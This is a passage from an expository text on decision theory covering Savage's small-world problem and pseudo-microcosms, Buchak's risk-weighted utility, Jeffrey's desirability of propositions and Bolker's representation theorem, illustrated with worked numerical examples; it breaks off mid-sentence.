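They prove that two constant acts are enough, as long as the agent prefers one to the other. Every consequence that some act could bring about with nonzero probability then has a utility, and expected utility determines the agent's preferences between all acts with finitely many consequences. They haven't extended this result to acts with infinitely many consequences, but they argue that a decision theory doesn't need such acts.

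Gaifman and Liu also obtain the same kind of probability measure as Savage without a technical assumption that he himself found peculiar. His proof requires the events to include the union of every infinite sequence of events, even though his probabilities only have to be additive for finitely many.

This makes the theory much easier to believe, because the traveller no longer has to imagine arriving on a cancelled flight. However, the simplified theory still assumes that a consequence that occurs in two different states is equally good in both.

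### Small worlds and grand worlds

Savage's rule that a person should choose between complete plans implies that she should consider every possible policy for the rest of her life, in the light of everything that might happen, and settle on one now. Savage associates this with the proverb "Look before you leap" and calls it "utterly ridiculous", since people can't even plan a picnic or play chess that way. In practice they follow the opposite proverb and cross each bridge when they come to it. For each decision they use a simplified description, or small world, in which they can look before they leap.

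A small world leaves out distinctions. Suppose someone is interested only in the one brown egg in a dozen. "The brown egg is rotten" is then a complete state of her small world. If the description covers all twelve eggs, the same statement is an event containing 2¹¹ = 2,048 states, one for each combination of good and rotten among the other eggs.

Consequences also leave out detail. Savage considers Jones, who can spend a thousand dollars on a sedan or a convertible, or keep the money. Each option seems to have a certain outcome, but how good that outcome is depends on things Jones doesn't know. The convertible is fragile, and is worth having mainly if he gets the long holiday in warm country that he hopes for. Neither car would be a good purchase if someone in his family were about to fall ill, and either would be better than cash if prices were about to rise sharply. Owning the convertible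 is a gamble on all of these things, so in a fully detailed description, or grand world, it is an act rather than a consequence. Similarly, buying a lottery ticket that might win the convertible is a gamble whose prizes are themselves gambles.

This is the same difficulty that Broome raised about the refreshing swim. Savage's contribution was to work out when it does any harm.

### When the two descriptions agree

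Let *k* be a small-world consequence, such as owning the convertible. Its value varies across the grand world. E(*k*) is its expected grand-world utility, and E(*k* | B) is its expected grand-world utility given an event B.

Suppose that *h* is a better small-world consequence than *g*, and consider the act "*h* if B, *g* if not". In the grand world, its expected utility is

P(B)·E(*h* | B) + P(not B)·E(*g* | not B) = E(*g*) + P(B)·E(*h* − *g* | B).

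If we treat *h* and *g* as having fixed values, we get a slightly different formula:

E(*g*) + P(B)·E(*h* − *g*).

The two results are equal if E(*h* − *g* | B) = E(*h* − *g*). In other words, learning that B is true must not change how much better *h* is than *g*. If this holds for every pair of consequences and every event with positive probability, the small world and the grand world always agree. Savage calls such a small world a microcosm.

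The condition allows a consequence's value to vary between states, as long as the differences in value between consequences stay the same. For example, it would still hold if good weather made every consequence better by 5 units. The condition is stronger than the third postulate, which requires *h* to remain better than *g*, but not by the same amount.

What happens if the preferences satisfy all seven postulates but the condition fails? Savage shows that the act "*h* if B, *g* if not" then has the value E(*g*) + Q(B)·E(*h* − *g*), where

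Q(B) = P(B)·E(*h* − *g* | B) / E(*h* − *g*).

Q has all the properties of a probability measure and fits the small-world preferences perfectly, so Savage's theorem yields Q, even though the person's actual probabilities are P. The utilities are still correct, which Savage found somewhat surprising. He calls a small world of this kind a pseudo-microcosm.

### A pseudo-microcosm

For example, suppose a woman may win up to seven days at the seaside next week, depending on the weather. She thinks sun and rain are equally likely. To her, *k* days are worth 2*k* units if it is sunny and *k* units if it rains. Her small world includes the weather and the number of days, but "three days at the seaside" counts as the same consequence in sun or rain.

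The act "*k* days if it is sunny, *m* days if it rains" is worth

½ × 2*k* + ½ × *m* = *k* + ½*m*.

The utility of *k* days, averaged over both kinds of weather, is ½ × 2*k* + ½ × *k* = 1.5*k*. We can therefore rewrite the value of the act as

⅔ × 1.5*k* + ⅓ × 1.5*m* = *k* + ½*m*.

Her preferences match those of someone who thinks sun has a probability of 2/3 and rain 1/3, and who values each day at 1.5 units whatever the weather. For example, she is indifferent between winning one day if it is sunny and winning two days if it rains. An observer who used Savage's test would conclude that she considers sun twice as likely as rain, when she considers them equally likely.

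The example has only two states, so it doesn't satisfy the sixth postulate, but adding an infinite sequence of coin tosses independent of the weather and the seaside fixes this. Savage's own example uses a unit square whose points are the grand-world states and whose vertical lines are the small-world states. Every prize is a multiple of one function on the square. If that function is on average twice as large on the left half as on the right, the theory assigns the left half probability 2/3, even though both halves have the same area.

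Nothing in the woman's preferences looks irrational. More days at the seaside are always better for her than fewer, so her preferences satisfy the third postulate. She would always rather stake a prize of extra days on sun, so they satisfy the fourth too. Bradley's hot chocolate example, by contrast, violates the third postulate, because whether hot chocolate is better than nothing depends on the weather.

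The mistake doesn't lead her to make bad choices as long as she follows her preferences, since they correctly reflect the grand world. But she can choose wrongly if she combines probabilities and utilities from different sources. Suppose she is choosing between four days if it is sunny and six days if it rains. The first is worth ½ × 8 = 4 and the second ½ × 6 = 3, so she should take the first. But if she multiplies her real probability of ½ by the small-world utilities, she gets ½ × 6 = 3 for the first and ½ × 9 = 4.5 for the second, and wrongly takes the second.

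The example also weakens the claim that choices determine beliefs. Choices determine beliefs only if each consequence has the same value in every state, or at least if the differences in value between consequences are the same in every state. Gaifman and Liu's simplification, which requires only two constant acts, doesn't help, because the example already has two, "no days whatever the weather" and "seven days whatever the weather".

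Adding other prizes can expose the mistake. If ten pounds are worth the same to the woman in sun and rain, she will be indifferent between staking them on sun and staking them on rain, although she would rather stake a day at the seaside on sun. Her preferences then violate the fourth postulate. Savage notes that if all the postulates hold, it is enough to have two consequences of different value that are each equally good throughout the grand world. But knowing that two such consequences exist requires knowing a good deal about the grand world, which the small world was supposed to make unnecessary. Savage says that a conversation with Francesco Brambilla forced him to accept this point.

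Savage still thought that the risk of being misled was remote. In an ordinary lottery, the value of a car or a thousand dollars doesn't depend on which numbers are drawn, so the condition holds. But he couldn't find a practical test for other cases, and he regarded that as a reason for caution.

Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, give conditions under which the best choice in a small world is also part of the best choice in the large one. They divide the facts into those the agent has considered and those she has not. If *v* is the utility that depends on the former and *w* the utility that depends on the latter, total utility must have the form

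*v* + *w* + *cvw*,

where *c* is a constant and both 1 + *cv* and 1 + *cw* are always positive. If *c* is zero, the two parts simply add up, and nothing else is needed. Otherwise the facts she has considered must also be probabilistically independent of those she has not.

This is related to Savage's condition. If one consequence is better than another by *d* in the part she has considered, it is better by *d*(1 + *cw*) in total. Independence ensures that learning about the considered facts doesn't change the average of 1 + *cw*, so the average difference between the consequences stays the same. The seaside example lacks this independence, because how pleasant the beach is depends on whether the sun is shining.

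Grant and Quiggin's conditions can hold in practice. For instance, they hold for someone who cares only about money and whose attitude to a gamble doesn't depend on how rich she is, provided her other income is independent of the gamble. But here too, checking this requires some knowledge of what the small world leaves out.

### Restricting the theory to small worlds

Savage couldn't say how to choose a small world, and thought it might always be a matter of judgment and experience. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, defends Savage for restricting the theory to small worlds and criticizes later Bayesians who apply it to everything. He compares them to people who insist on Euclid's geometry for the whole surface of the earth. Euclid's geometry is accurate enough for a triangle drawn in a field, but the angles of a triangle that covers a large part of the globe can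 add up to much more than 180 degrees.

Binmore's argument depends on where the probabilities come from. Savage's postulates require a person's decisions to be consistent, but not her beliefs to be accurate. Binmore thinks consistency is valuable because a person can improve her first impressions by considering what she would believe if she learned various things, noticing where these judgments conflict, and revising them until they fit together. Savage did this himself when the economist Maurice Allais presented him with a set of choices in Paris and his answers were inconsistent.

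This process is only possible if she can foresee everything she might learn. If she can't, it may be sensible to respond to a surprise by rethinking her beliefs from the start instead of updating them by a rule she adopted in advance. Binmore points out that nobody would blame Newton for failing to consider that a photon might be in two places at once.

Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to carry "Look before you leap" to extremes, but added that the principle was still the right thing to study. Binmore says that Savage used these words about applying his theory outside a small world, which is slightly too strong. Still, Savage did accept that any realistic use of the theory depends on small worlds, so Binmore's conclusion is close to his.

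Drechsler (2012), in *Rationality, decisions and large worlds*, distinguishes three ways in which a decision can fail to fit into a small world. A person may be unable to settle on a single probability for each state, she may not know which consequence an act would have in a given state, or her list of states may be incomplete. Savage handled the second problem by dividing the states more finely, as he did with the rotten egg. This works only if the person can think of the relevant distinction, and each division makes the small world larger.

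Binmore's defence seems right about learning, but it doesn't solve the problem of pseudo-microcosms. The woman who may go to the seaside can foresee everything in her small world, and all her preferences are consistent. But she wrongly assumes that a day at the seaside is the same consequence in sun and rain, and she can't discover this error by checking her preferences within that small world.

Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, is more critical. Savage thought his postulates were standards for rational choice, so he didn't see frequent violations as a reason to reject them. Shafer argues that Savage's case for the postulates relies on factual assumptions that experiments have refuted. He thinks people construct probabilities, preferences and small worlds while thinking about a decision. He therefore treats an expected-utility calculation as an argument by analogy, which compares the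 person's problem to that of a gambler in a game of pure chance. The analogy is more convincing in some cases than in others.

The seaside example supports this view, because the value of the holiday depends on which state occurs, while the value of a prize in a game of chance doesn't depend on which number wins. Savage's example of a safe small world, a lottery, also fits this view. But Shafer's view gives up much of what made the theory attractive. If a person constructs her probabilities partly by choosing an analogy, her choices can't reveal probabilities she had all along.

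### Values that do not depend on how we divide the outcomes

Another response is to change what has a utility. In the chapter *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* (1999), James Joyce names constant acts and small-world decisions as the main problems with Savage's theorem. He wants a partition-invariant theory, in which an act has the same value however finely we divide its possible outcomes.

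We can do this in the seaside example by giving "*k* days in the sun" a utility of 2*k* and "*k* days in the rain" a utility of *k*. With even chances, the calculation then gives the right answer. Dividing the outcomes further makes no difference, as long as the utility of each coarse outcome is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the finer ones it includes, as with the −20 for a swim with cramp.

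This solves the problem but removes Savage's way of measuring belief. "Three days in the sun" can't happen if it rains, so we can no longer stake the same prize on sun and then on rain. Joyce prefers to build on Bolker's theorem, which doesn't rely on constant acts.

Joyce also describes an attempt by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to use Savage's theorem for causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would bring about. Gibbard adds the requirement that the agent be certain her act has no influence on which state obtains. She must also be certain, for each act and state, whether each thing she cares about would happen, so a state would have to determine how pleasant the beach will be. This avoids pseudo-microcosms by including everything that matters to her in the description, but it gives up most of the simplification that small worlds were meant to provide.

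Partition invariance is easy to take for granted because expected utility has it. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, show what happens when a theory does not. They discuss the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, which allows people to give extra weight to bad outcomes. If *u₁* to *uₙ* are the utilities of the outcomes from worst to best, and *p₁* to *pₙ* are their probabilities, the value of a gamble is

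*u₁* + r(*p₂* + … + *pₙ*)(*u₂* − *u₁*) + … + r(*pₙ*)(*uₙ* − *uₙ₋₁*).

The agent starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. If r(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(*p*) = *p*², possible improvements count for less, and the agent is averse to risk.

If r(*p*) = *p*², a gamble with equal chances of 0, 1 and 2 is worth (2/3)² × 1 + (1/3)² × 1 = 5/9. Suppose we combine the two worse outcomes into one. Given that one of them occurs, 0 and 1 are equally likely, so the combined outcome is worth (1/2)² × 1 = 1/4. The whole gamble is then worth 1/4 + (1/3)² × (2 − 1/4) = 4/9. Its value has fallen only because we described it in less detail. With ordinary expected utility, the combined outcome is worth 1/2 and the gamble is worth 1 under both descriptions.

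This matters for the choices that made Savage change his mind in Paris. In one common version, Allais asks people to choose first between A and B, and then between C and D:

| Gamble | Nothing | $1 million | $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| C | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| D | 89% | 11% | 0% |

Most people prefer A to B, and many of them also prefer C to D. These preferences are together inconsistent with expected utility theory, because in both pairs the riskier gamble replaces an 11% chance of $1 million with a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Buchak's theory allows both preferences. With utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million, and r(*p*) = *p*², A is worth 1 and B 0.9901, while C is worth 0.02 and D 0.0121.

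But someone who wins a million dollars can still fall ill, lose the money in a lawsuit or have an unusually happy life. Buchak accepts that her theory applies only to final outcomes, which include everything the agent cares about. Thoma and Weisberg therefore replace each prize with a bell curve of possible lives, centred on the prize's utility with a standard deviation of 0.2. A is then worth about 0.887 and B about 0.900, so the theory recommends B. It still recommends C over D, so it no longer produces the pattern it was supposed to explain.

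They tried other functions of the form r(*p*) = *p*ˣ, with *x* between 1 and 10, but none restored the pattern. If life is more predictable, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the theory recommends A and C again at *x* = 2.05. But a standard deviation of 0.2 already implies that the agent is more than 99.9999% certain that life without the million will be worse than the life she would normally expect with it, and 0.1 requires far greater certainty.

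These figures depend on the bell curves. A different model of how lives turn out might give results more favorable to Buchak's theory, but the difference between 5/9 and 4/9 would be the same under any such model.

Thoma and Weisberg consider the reply that people think of the million as certain, and that a person may decide for herself how far ahead to look. Edward McClennen held a view of this kind, on which an agent has to stop somewhere and treat the outcomes at that point as final. But her decision may then depend on where she stops. If adding a detail would change her choice, that seems to be a good reason to include it.

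## Jeffrey: the desirability of propositions

Savage's small-worlds problem arises because a consequence can be better in one state than in another. Richard Jeffrey avoided it in *The Logic of Decision* (1965) by treating both states and consequences as propositions. An agent has degrees of belief in these propositions and degrees of desire for them. Jeffrey called the degree of desire for a proposition its desirability.

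In *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, Bradley (2015) points out that the same fact can be a state for one person and a consequence for another. Flooding is a state for someone buying a house near a river, but a consequence for someone making environmental policy. The distinction is useful in a particular decision, but it has no basis in logic. Acts are propositions too, ones the agent can make true at will, such as "I take the bus".

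The ranking also includes propositions nobody can choose. In *Decision*, his later account of the theory, Jeffrey notes that a person can prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one even though she knows she can't affect the weather.

The standard interpretation, which Savage suggested to Jeffrey, is that desirability measures news value, or how much the agent would welcome the news that a proposition is true. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) also gives a more general interpretation, on which desirability measures how much difference the proposition's truth makes compared with what the agent expected. The news value of an act, such as taking the bus, is how pleased the agent would be to learn that she is going to do it. An act can be good news without causing anything good, which leads to the objection from correlated choices.

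### Why desirabilities don't add up

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* introduces Jeffrey's rule with a picnic that will be in Alder Park, Buckeye Park or Cedar Park. Suppose one guest likes Alder best and finds Cedar inconvenient. The numbers are again invented.

| Park | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | 0.3 | 10 |
| Buckeye | 0.1 | 6 |
| Cedar | 0.6 | −6 |

For her, the desirability of "Alder or Buckeye" should be somewhere between 6 and 10. Its probability is the sum 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, but desirabilities don't add up in the same way. If they did, its desirability would be 16, and she would be more pleased to hear "Alder or Buckeye" than to hear "Alder", her favourite.

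It shouldn't be exactly halfway between them, because if the picnic isn't in Cedar, it is three times as likely to be in Alder as in Buckeye. Jeffrey's rule takes this into account. If A and B are incompatible and "A or B" has positive probability, then

U(A or B) = U(A) × P(A | A or B) + U(B) × P(B | A or B).

The probability of Alder given "Alder or Buckeye" is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75, so the desirability of "Alder or Buckeye" is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 = 9.

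The rule uses conditional probabilities because desirability measures how good things would be if the proposition were true, not how likely it is to be true. With unconditional probabilities, we would get 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 3.6, which is less than the value of either park. If the probabilities of Alder and Buckeye fell to 0.03 and 0.01, we would get 0.36. Every improbable proposition would have a desirability close to zero just because it was improbable. With conditional probabilities, the answer is still 9, because Alder is still three times as likely as Buckeye.

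The answer does change if the ratio changes. If Alder had a probability of 0.1 and Buckeye 0.3, "Alder or Buckeye" would be worth only 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7. Schwarz's *A note on the scaling of desirability* describes the opposite case, in which someone learns that the better of two alternatives is the more likely one, so the disjunction becomes more desirable.

As Broome emphasizes, propositions keep their own probabilities when we combine them with "or", whereas a gamble assigns them artificial ones.

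### Death before dishonour

The rule also determines which patterns of preference are consistent. For example, if A and B are incompatible and A is at least as good as B, then "A or B" can't be better than A or worse than B, because its desirability is an average of theirs.

Other principles sound just as plausible but fail. If someone prefers death to dishonour, it seems that she should prefer not being dishonoured to not being dead. *Decision* gives a counterexample about a person who means to kill herself if she is dishonoured today:

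| Today and tomorrow | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonoured, then dead | 0.33 | 0 |
| Not dishonoured, but dead | 0.33 | 1 |
| Dishonoured, but alive | 0.01 | −100 |
| Not dishonoured, and alive | 0.33 | 10 |

The desirability of being dead tomorrow is 0.5, the average of 0 and 1. The desirability of being dishonoured is (0.33 × 0 − 0.01 × 100) / 0.34, or about −2.9, so she prefers death to dishonour. However, she also prefers being alive tomorrow, which has a desirability of about 6.8, to not being dishonoured, which has a desirability of 5.5.

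The reason is that if she learns she will be alive tomorrow, she can be about 97% confident that she won't be dishonoured either, but if she learns only that she won't be dishonoured, she still has an even chance of dying. The principle fails because the value of a proposition includes whatever the agent expects to come with it, so death and dishonour can't be compared as if each came alone.

### Why it doesn't matter how we divide a proposition

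A partition is a set of propositions of which exactly one must be true, such as "it rains" and "it doesn't rain". We can calculate a proposition's desirability by dividing the proposition along any partition, and every partition gives the same result.

To prove this, we multiply both sides of Jeffrey's rule by P(A or B). Since P(A | A or B) × P(A or B) = P(A), and similarly for B, we get

U(A or B) × P(A or B) = U(A) × P(A) + U(B) × P(B).

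Let V(X) stand for U(X) × P(X). The equation then becomes V(A or B) = V(A) + V(B), so desirabilities add up only once they are multiplied by probabilities. Broome regards V as a convenient construction, and desirability is then the quotient V / P.

Now let S₁, …, Sₙ be a partition, and let A be a proposition with positive probability. A is logically equivalent to "(A and S₁) or … or (A and Sₙ)", and equivalent propositions have the same desirability. Since the parts are incompatible, we can apply the equation repeatedly to get

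V(A) = V(A and S₁) + … + V(A and Sₙ).

Dividing by P(A) gives

U(A) = U(A and S₁) × P(S₁ | A) + … + U(A and Sₙ) × P(Sₙ | A).

(We can leave out any part with probability zero.) The left side doesn't mention the partition, so every partition must give the same result.

We can check this by adding the weather to the picnic:

| Park and weather | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| Alder, dry | 0.20 | 14 |
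| Alder, wet | 0.10 | 2 |
| Buckeye, dry | 0.05 | 10 |
| Buckeye, wet | 0.05 | 2 |

These numbers give Alder and Buckeye the same desirabilities as before, 10 and 6, so dividing "Alder or Buckeye" by park gives 9. If we divide it by weather instead, the dry part has probability 0.25 and desirability (0.20 × 14 + 0.05 × 10) / 0.25 = 13.2. The wet part has probability 0.15 and desirability 2. The average is (0.25 × 13.2 + 0.15 × 2) / 0.4, which is also 9.

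### Coarse and fine descriptions

Jeffrey's formula avoids the mistake in the seaside example because it uses the value of "A and S₁" in S₁ and of "A and S₂" in S₂. A calculation that leaves out the weather therefore gives the same result as one that includes it.

In *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, Joyce (2000) argues that every decision theory needs Jeffrey's account of rational desire for this reason, although he rejects Jeffrey's account of what to choose.

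Bradley illustrates the practical advantage with health insurance. Money may be worth more to someone who is ill and needs to pay for help, or less to someone who is too ill to enjoy it. To apply Savage's theory, we would have to describe the consequences in enough detail that their value didn't depend on the person's health, possibly including how much support her family would give her, what services the state provides, and how she would feel. In Jeffrey's theory, she values the proposition "I am insured and ill" directly.

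Insurance may also make her less careful about her health. Suppose she values being insured and healthy at 8, insured and ill at 2, uninsured and healthy at 10, and uninsured and ill at −20. If her chance of falling ill is 10% either way, buying insurance is worth 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2 = 7.4 and going without is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. But if being insured would raise the chance to 20%, buying it is worth only 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8, and she should go without.

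Savage requires states whose probabilities don't depend on the act, so he would have to replace "ill" and "healthy" with the underlying genetic and environmental factors. Jeffrey can keep "ill" and "healthy" because he uses the probability of illness given that she buys insurance. The encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl* notes that the theory therefore contains no causal notions. Any influence of acts on states appears only in the conditional probabilities.

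However, partition invariance means only that the coarse and fine calculations agree if the agent's desirabilities already obey the rule, so it doesn't make coarse descriptions safe to use. If the guest assigns "Alder or Buckeye" a desirability of 9 without thinking about rain, she might have assigned it a different value if she had. Jeffrey's agent can value vague propositions, but she has to take the missing details into account.

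She gains the freedom to decide which details to spell out. Bradley suggests choosing those that could change the decision and that she can judge. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella should consider rain but not dust storms on Mars. If she has no idea how likely rain is, including it won't help her much either.

### What we want depends on what we believe

A proposition's desirability is an average weighted by probabilities, so it generally changes when the probabilities do. The exceptions are propositions that are equally good however they come true, and Jeffrey's theory doesn't require there to be any.

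The dependence is so close that we can calculate an agent's probabilities from her desirabilities. Let T be the necessary proposition "A or not A". Jeffrey's rule implies that

U(T) = U(A) × P(A) + U(not A) × (1 − P(A)),

and if A and "not A" differ in desirability, we can solve this for P(A):

P(A) = (U(T) − U(not A)) / (U(A) − U(not A)).

In the original picnic example, U(T) is 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 − 0.6 × 6 = 0. The desirability of "Cedar" is −6, and that of "not Cedar", which is equivalent to "Alder or Buckeye", is 9. The formula correctly gives the probability of Cedar as (0 − 9) / (−6 − 9) = 0.6. This calculation starts from numerical desirabilities, and Bolker's theorem shows how far preferences alone determine them.

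Broome describes a problem this creates for a government that wants to respect people's wants without relying on their beliefs. In a theory with fixed outcomes, it could ask people how much they value each outcome and then use its own probabilities. For instance, if the guests vote for Alder only because they wrongly think it will be dry, the organizer could ask them to rank "Alder, dry" and "Alder, wet" instead. But how much they want a dry picnic in Alder may depend on further beliefs, just as the value of a swim depended on the risk of cramp.

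Bradley doesn't think anything valuable is lost. He considers what Ken Binmore calls Aesop's Principle, that preferences, beliefs and judgments about what is feasible should be independent of each other. Bradley replies that decision theory requires most preferences to depend on beliefs. For example, what we want to wear should depend on what weather we expect. The principle could only apply to preferences that nothing we learned would change, and he sees no reason to think we have any. Even wealth and good health would lose their appeal if they made other people envious enough to kill us.

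This seems right for individual choice, where a person uses her own beliefs anyway. It doesn't solve the government's problem, which arises because other people's beliefs may be wrong. In practice, the government could ask about propositions specific enough that the remaining differences in belief don't matter much, but it would have to judge for itself how specific they need to be.

### Neutral and impossible propositions

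A necessary proposition T always has probability 1, the highest possible, but it need not have the highest desirability. If it did, someone who hoped for dry weather would have to want "it will rain or it won't" at least as much as "it won't rain", which is absurd. One could say that it makes no sense to ask how much someone wants a thing that is bound to be true. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* acknowledges that this fits ordinary usage better, but gives T a desirability for convenience. That desirability marks the point between wanting something to be true and wanting it to be false.

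This also fits the idea of news value, since hearing that a necessary proposition is true is no news at all. Jeffrey conventionally sets U(T) at 0. It follows from the rule that

U(A) × P(A) = −U(not A) × P(not A).

If A is good news, "not A" must be bad news, and whichever is less likely has the desirability further from zero. In the example, multiplying each probability by its desirability gives 0.6 × (−6) = −3.6 and 0.4 × 9 = 3.6, which sum to zero.

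A proposition can be neutral even if the agent finds it intolerable. Suppose the guest becomes 96% confident that the picnic will be in Cedar, while Alder is still three times as likely as Buckeye. With the original desirabilities, T would have a value of 0.04 × 9 − 0.96 × 6 = −5.4. To bring it back to 0, we add 5.4 to every desirability, so Cedar's becomes −0.6 and that of "not Cedar" becomes 14.4. She likes Cedar no better than before, but she now expects it, so hearing that the picnic is there would hardly disappoint her.

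As she approaches certainty in Cedar, its desirability approaches 0. Jeffrey concluded that nobody can desire something to be true if she already believes it is. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* traces this idea to Plato's *Symposium*, where Socrates claims that people desire only what they don't have.

The same paper uses this result against the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis had argued that rationality can't require people to desire things exactly to the degree that they believe them to be good. He assumed that learning A doesn't change A's desirability. But if A has a desirability of 10 before the agent learns it and 0 afterwards, this assumption is false.

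This objection depends on keeping the desirability of T fixed. Suppose the guest learns that the picnic will be in Alder. If T stays at 0, the desirability of Alder falls from 10 to 0, that of "Alder, dry" from 14 to 4, and that of "Alder, wet" from 2 to −8. If we instead keep the values of the specific possibilities fixed, Alder stays at 10, as Lewis assumed, and T rises from 0 to 10. The two scales rank everything she still considers possible in the same order. The first is the natural choice if desirability measures how welcome news would be, and the second if it measures how good she expects things to be.

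The impossible proposition F, "A and not A", isn't in the ranking. Its probability is 0, so there are no conditional probabilities given F to calculate an average with, and V(F) / P(F) would be 0 / 0. We can't just choose a place for it either. If A is better than B and they are incompatible, "A or B" should rank between them. F is incompatible with every proposition, so if some A were better than F, "A or F" would have to be worse than A. But "A or F" is logically equivalent to A. The same argument applies if F is better than A, so F would have to be exactly as good as every other proposition, which would make the agent indifferent between all of them.

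Broome points out that a similar argument excludes propositions that are possible but have probability 0. Bolker answers that an agent can leave them out of the algebra.

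## Bolker's theorem and how far preferences fix probability and desirability

Jeffrey's rule relates an agent's desirabilities to her probabilities, but it doesn't show that we could find either by studying her preferences. Bolker proved the theorem Jeffrey needed. In his dissertation he studied orderings in which "A or B" always ranks between A and B, hoping to use them in the mathematics of quantum mechanics. He recalls in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* that he never came close to that goal. He published the mathematics in *Functions resembling quotients of measures* (1966) and applied it to decision theory in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967). Jeffrey acknowledged in *Axiomatizing the logic of decision* (1978) that Bolker's theorem predated his book and made it possible.

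### What the theorem assumes

The propositions have to form a complete atomless Boolean algebra with the impossible proposition F removed. "Complete" means that the algebra contains the disjunction of any collection of incompatible propositions in it, even an infinite one.

We can picture the algebra Broome uses by imagining a number picked at random between 0 and 1. Each proposition states that the number is in a certain set. Sets that differ only by something with probability zero count as the same proposition, so "The number is exactly 0.5" is the same proposition as F. Any proposition other than F can be made more specific, for example by cutting its set in half. Broome regrets that no simpler algebra meets the conditions.

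The agent's preferences between these propositions have to meet four conditions:

- **Ordering.** She can rank any two propositions, and the ranking is transitive.
- **Continuity.** Small changes to a proposition don't make its rank jump. For example, "the number is below 0.4", "below 0.49", "below 0.499" and so on approach "below 0.5". If "below 0.5" ranks strictly between two other propositions, so do all but finitely many members of the series.
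- **Averaging.** If A and B are incompatible and A is better than B, then "A or B" is worse than A and better than B. If A and B are equally good, "A or B" is exactly as good as they are.
- **Impartiality.** Suppose A, B and C are incompatible with each other, A and B are equally good, and C is better or worse than they are. If "A or C" is exactly as good as "B or C", then "A or D" is exactly as good as "B or D" for every D incompatible with A and B.

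Averaging resembles the independence axiom of other theories, which implies that a gamble between two prospects ranks between them. Broome points out that averaging is much weaker. Independence applies to gambles with any probabilities, while averaging applies only to "A or B" with the probabilities that A and B already have.

### How impartiality tests for equal probability

Samet and Schmeidler (2019), in *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, prove a similar theorem and illustrate it with the example of Eve, who has submitted a paper to a journal. The journal will accept it, reject it or ask for a revision. Either Alice or Bob will handle it, and Eve doesn't care which of them does, except that one may be more likely to accept it.

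Suppose that either acceptance has a desirability of 10 and revision has a desirability of 4, and that the probability of "Alice accepts it" is 0.2, that of "Bob accepts it" is 0.1, and that of revision is 0.4. By Jeffrey's rule, the desirability of "Alice accepts it, or revision" is (0.2 × 10 + 0.4 × 4) / 0.6 = 6. The desirability of "Bob accepts it, or revision" is (0.1 × 10 + 0.4 × 4) / 0.5 = 5.2. The two acceptances are equally desirable, so these values differ only because Alice's acceptance is more probable and therefore has more weight relative to revision. If Eve had found the two disjunctions equally desirable, we could have concluded that the two acceptances were equally probable.

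We could have used rejection instead of revision. Impartiality ensures that the test gives the same answer whichever third proposition we use.

Averaging doesn't ensure this. Imagine an agent who values a proposition at the number x for which the sum of

probability × (x − value)³

over all the ways the proposition could be true is zero. (Without the cube, this would be Jeffrey's rule.) Her preferences satisfy the averaging condition. Let A have a probability of 0.2 and a value of 1 however it comes true. Let B have a probability of 0.05 and be equally likely to turn out at 0 or 2, so it is also worth 1. If C has a probability of 0.2 and a value of 3, then "A or C" and "B or C" are both worth 2, and the test implies that A and B are equally probable. But if D has a probability of 0.2 and a value of 5, "A or D" is worth 3 and "B or D" about 3.3, so A now seems more probable than B. Impartiality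 excludes agents like this, for whom the spread of values within B affects how it combines with other propositions.

Broome finds the axiom unsatisfactory in one respect. We expect the test to work because we think a disjunction's desirability is a probability-weighted average, but the theorem should derive that claim rather than rely on it. But he adds that Savage's fourth postulate has the same problem. We expect bets on two events to compare the same way whatever the prizes because we already think a gamble's value is a probability-weighted average. Bradley agrees that both axioms rely on expected utility theory.

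This reply shows only that Bolker is no worse off than Savage. Samet and Schmeidler's explanation presupposes somewhat less, because it requires no formula, only that if two propositions are equally good, the more likely one has more influence on the value of a disjunction. The agent who uses cubes would still reject that, and she isn't obviously irrational.

### From a ranking to numbers

Bolker's existence theorem states that if an agent's preferences meet these conditions, there are a probability measure P and a signed measure V such that she finds A at least as good as B exactly when

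V(A) / P(A) ≥ V(B) / P(B).

A signed measure V, like a probability P, adds up over incompatible propositions, but V can be negative. The agent's desirability U is the quotient V / P, which obeys Jeffrey's rule because V and P both add up. Bolker assumes continuity, so his probabilities also add up over infinite sequences of incompatible propositions. Samet and Schmeidler don't assume continuity and, like Savage, get probabilities that add up only over finitely many incompatible propositions.

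To explain the proof, Bolker uses a function that he named after Jeffrey. For any number x and proposition A, let

J(x, A) = x·P(A) − V(A) = P(A)(x − U(A)).

For a fixed x, the value of J for a disjunction of incompatible propositions is the sum of its values for the disjuncts. For a fixed A, J increases with x and is zero only when x equals the desirability of A. So at any given x, J is zero for propositions whose desirability is x, negative for better ones and positive for worse ones.

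The proof has to construct these scales from preferences alone. Bolker first shows that any continuous ordering that satisfies the averaging condition has a function J with these two properties. This isn't enough to get probabilities and desirabilities, because the agent who uses cubes also has such a function, the sum of probability × (x − value)³.

For each x, J(x, ·) is a signed measure. Bolker proves that the ordering is impartial exactly when all of these measures are linear combinations of just two. When it is impartial, we can choose P and V as the two measures and number the levels so that J has the form x·P − V. For the agent who uses cubes, we would need four measures, because expanding (x − value)³ gives four terms. Bolker has asked whether there is an interesting decision theory that needs three.

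### How many probabilities fit the same preferences

P and V are not the only pair that fits the agent's preferences. Bolker's uniqueness theorem states that P′ and V′ represent the same preferences exactly when there are numbers a, b, c and d such that

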